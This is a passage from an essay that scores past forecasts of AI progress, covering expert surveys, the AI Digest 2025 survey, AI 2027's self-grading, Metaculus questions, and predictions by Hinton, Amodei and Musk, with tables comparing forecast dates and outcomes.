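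The score also depends on how milestones are judged. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, should it choose to. Outsiders can't check that, so Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown in public, and allowed them the extra year. He put the true number of milestones met between seven and 15.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list later in 2023 and disagreed with Levermore about one item. Levermore had ruled that AI couldn't yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Alexander ruled that it could, and dated this to 2023, the year the researchers had given. Both may have been right when they ruled, a few months apart. But changing only that ruling in Levermore's method raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

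Alexander counted six milestones that came later than the researchers' median forecast and six that came earlier. The late ones included beating the best players at StarCraft and Angry Birds.

Some of the rulings from 2023 are now out of date.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Ruling in 2023 | In October 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | Disputed | Met |
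| Match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2051 | Not met | Met in 2025, by DeepSeek's own account |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Not met | Proofs yes, but people mostly still choose the problems |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | Not met | Shown for the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The researchers' forecast was therefore about 26 years too late. Their forecast for the theorems may be 40 years too late, depending on how strictly we read the word "find".

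Fifteen of the 32 milestones have a median date of 2026, so this would be a good year to score the whole list again, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much too late. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median date and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did.

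Some milestones had been reached before the 2022 survey. In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion. Grace kept the poker milestone so that the two surveys would match, and the median answer in 2022 was that AI would reach it in 2027.

The researchers may have thought the question was a trick. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, met five more milestones at once. The researchers had expected these to take four to ten years.

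Alexander suspects that similar groups of researchers did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 partly because they were giving the number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. If "hard but not hopeless" always means about six years, a forecast made in 2016 is right about something that happens in 2022, while the same forecast made in 2022 is about six years too late. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and always giving the same number of years.

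This explanation makes the good score from 2016 look rather lucky, but doesn't prove it was, because most of the 2022 respondents were new and only 45 had taken part both times.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters get feedback while it can still help them. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a similar exercise around the start of 2025, asking people to predict how the year would end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses.

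The respondents were not a typical group. Most came from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
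| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
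| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, except on Cybench. They greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. A few thought AI would already be taking many jobs, so they expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the main problem.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly accidental. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. The benchmark itself also changed, as Epoch's corrections in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

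Faulty tests, rather than overestimates of the models' ability, may similarly explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held scores down. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

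The revenue forecast is harder to excuse. The survey gave a starting figure that was a few months old, but tripling even the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

The forecasters also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge their accuracy.

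The AI Futures Project, which helped to analyse the survey, drew a bolder conclusion in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It said that because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, we would "naively" seem to be on track for human-level machines in 2030. The qualifier matters because people who expected such machines after 2030 did at least as well on the same benchmarks, so the scores support later dates just as much.

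### How AI 2027 graded itself

The AI Futures Project had also published its own forecasts in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a detailed story in which, during 2027, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence. It includes enough numbers for others to check its forecasts.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at roughly 65% of the pace in the story. A pace of 100% would mean that the world had kept up, and 50% that it had moved half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the authors expected the best score to go from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and it reached 74.5%. A simple version of the calculation is

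> (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

so this benchmark moved at about a fifth of the predicted pace.

The overall result depends on how the 15 predictions are combined. Seven were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected. When every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The paper instead groups the predictions by subject and gives each subject the same weight, which lowers the result to between 58% and 66%. Its reason is that computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. The argument is reasonable, and the method also gave the forecasters a lower score.

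Other grades depended on which version of the forecast was used for comparison. The research group METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace in the published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained a mistake.

The AI Futures Project also marked itself down for predicting that AI would speed up AI research more than it has. It told a reader that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that it had made the estimate before METR published an experiment in which programmers who used AI tools took longer to do their work. Its forecast of the growth since then wasn't far off.

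In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders explains that the 80% score for finance averages revenue, which was ahead of the story, and company valuations, which were behind. Both patterns have continued. For 2026, the story gave the leading company annualized revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion.

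At 65% of the original pace, the year of rapid change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power to slow, so they estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Grading your own forecasts invites leniency, but it's better than not grading them. Forecasters who make bold predictions should miss often, and the tally gives no probabilities, so we can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good.

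### Hinton, Amodei and Musk

The best-known forecasts come from speeches and interviews and have no scoring rule, but they can still be judged by their wording.

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

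The forecast had not come true by 2021. Software could match specialists at particular jobs, such as finding signs of one disease on one type of scan, but a radiologist looks for hundreds of things, compares old scans with new ones and talks to other doctors. The ten years end in late 2026. AI has clearly become useful since then. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those without it, and the number of scan readings fell by 44%. But the trial tested AI working alongside radiologists, so it doesn't show that AI does better without them.

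Hinton's advice about training has held up less well than his forecast. If hospitals had followed it, they would now be short of radiologists, even if he turns out to be right about image analysis. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

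Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the world's, he was wrong by a wide margin. Even Google, which had every reason to use its own tools, had put the figure for its new code at well over 30% that April, far below 90%. Amodei later said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That is up from the low single digits in early 2025, but it doesn't establish 90%, even eight months after the deadline and at a company that was probably further along than almost any other.

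A model may have been able to write 90% of a typical company's code well before companies used it to do so. But Amodei predicted how much code AI would be writing, so slow adoption counts against his forecast. It wouldn't count against Hinton's, because he said only that deep learning would do better than radiologists, not that hospitals would use it. Many arguments about whether a forecast came true are about whether the forecaster meant capability or adoption.

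In April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that if AGI means an AI "smarter than the smartest human", it would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. The final deadline was therefore April 2026.

Musk proposed no test, but we can see without a precise one that his forecast was too early. In March 2026 the best score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, though members of the public had completed its games on their first attempt. An AI that can't complete these games isn't smarter than the smartest human at everything. Six months later Astra could play them very well, so Musk's supporters may feel that he was only slightly wrong. *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists his forecast as "by end of 2026", which hasn't passed.

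All three were too optimistic about timing but, as with Simon's and Good's forecasts, people remember them partly for being so bold.

### How wording changes the date

Grace's survey included two questions about human-level AI that should have had nearly the same answer: when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for any occupation.

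| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is about 70 years later. The 2023 figures, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), come from 2,778 researchers, so a larger sample didn't remove the inconsistency.

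The researchers saw a list of particular jobs before the question about occupations. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and lorry drivers may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything. Alexander offers a simpler explanation, which could be true as well: most of these researchers had never thought carefully about the question and made up an answer on the spot.

Smaller changes in how a question is asked also affect the answers. Levermore reports that when Grace asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years, but when she asked for the chance that it would happen within ten years, the median was 27.5%. People who quote "the experts' date" for human-level AI usually don't know that it is one of several.

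Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) concerns the same olympiad as the 2022 tournament, but requires a system that anyone can download. The question therefore remained open after OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard in July 2025. In a copy of the page from October 2025, the median forecast was June 2026.

### Metaculus on weak and general AI

Metaculus has two popular questions about AGI, each with a list of tests. Its users weight the evidence as they like, and the site combines their forecasts.

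| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, including images and sound |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what words like "it" refer to, 90% correct; beat three-quarters of people in the mathematics part of the SAT | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
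| Other skills | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems; build a detailed model car from its instructions |
| Median in October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In both cases, one system has to pass everything. Neither question had resolved when Metaculus listed its forecasts on 26 July 2026.

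The forecast date for general AI moved eight years closer in less than four years. The date for weakly general AI hardly moved between those two readings, although it had jumped six years closer earlier in 2022, according to one of the tournament teams that Hadshar quotes. The small change looks strange after four years of rapid progress, since language models can now easily do the parts about ambiguous sentences and school mathematics. The likely obstacle is that somebody has to test a single system on an old style of Turing test and an Atari game from 1984 and publish the results, and no company has much to gain from that. The forecast therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests, as well as on what AI can do.

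Forecasts depend on who is asked as well as on the question. The 2022 tournament asked about advanced AI using tests similar to Metaculus's: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields, programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It left out the model car, so its standard should have been easier to meet than that of Metaculus's "general AI" question. Yet the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while Metaculus users were then forecasting 2040 for the harder question.

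Metaculus has a decent record, but a weaker one on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who analyzed 1,373 yes-or-no questions and compared Metaculus with a simple formula based on past frequencies. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all the questions and by 0.88 over the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

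### Where the errors fell

Since 2016, forecasters have mostly expected progress in mathematics, writing and coding to come later than it did. The researchers in Grace's surveys and both groups in the 2022 tournament made this mistake. Even the AI Digest's readers, who expected faster progress than almost anyone, gave forecasts for hacking and revenue that were too low.

Forecasts for physical skills and some games erred in the other direction, predicting success too early. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by 2022 and to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020, but the graders did not accept that AI had done either by those dates. Levermore noticed the same split between text and robots in his results, roughly as Moravec would have predicted.

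Forecasts of how the rest of society would respond were also too early. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, programmers at most companies still wrote much of their own code in 2025, and hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem. The big exception was AI revenue, which grew much faster than forecasters expected. Reorganising a hospital around a new tool can take years, much longer than buying a subscription.

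None of these scored forecasts is about whether a machine has a mind. The closest is a 2022 tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. The question will have a clear result, but Bostrom could say yes because of what the systems can do, without believing they understand or feel anything.

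A forecasting question about AI consciousness could be scored if it asked, for example, whether most philosophers of mind in a 2035 survey will say that some AI system is conscious. The question has a date and a criterion, so forecasters could give a probability and later receive a Brier score. That score would measure how well they predicted the philosophers' opinions, which might be wrong about whether the system is conscious.
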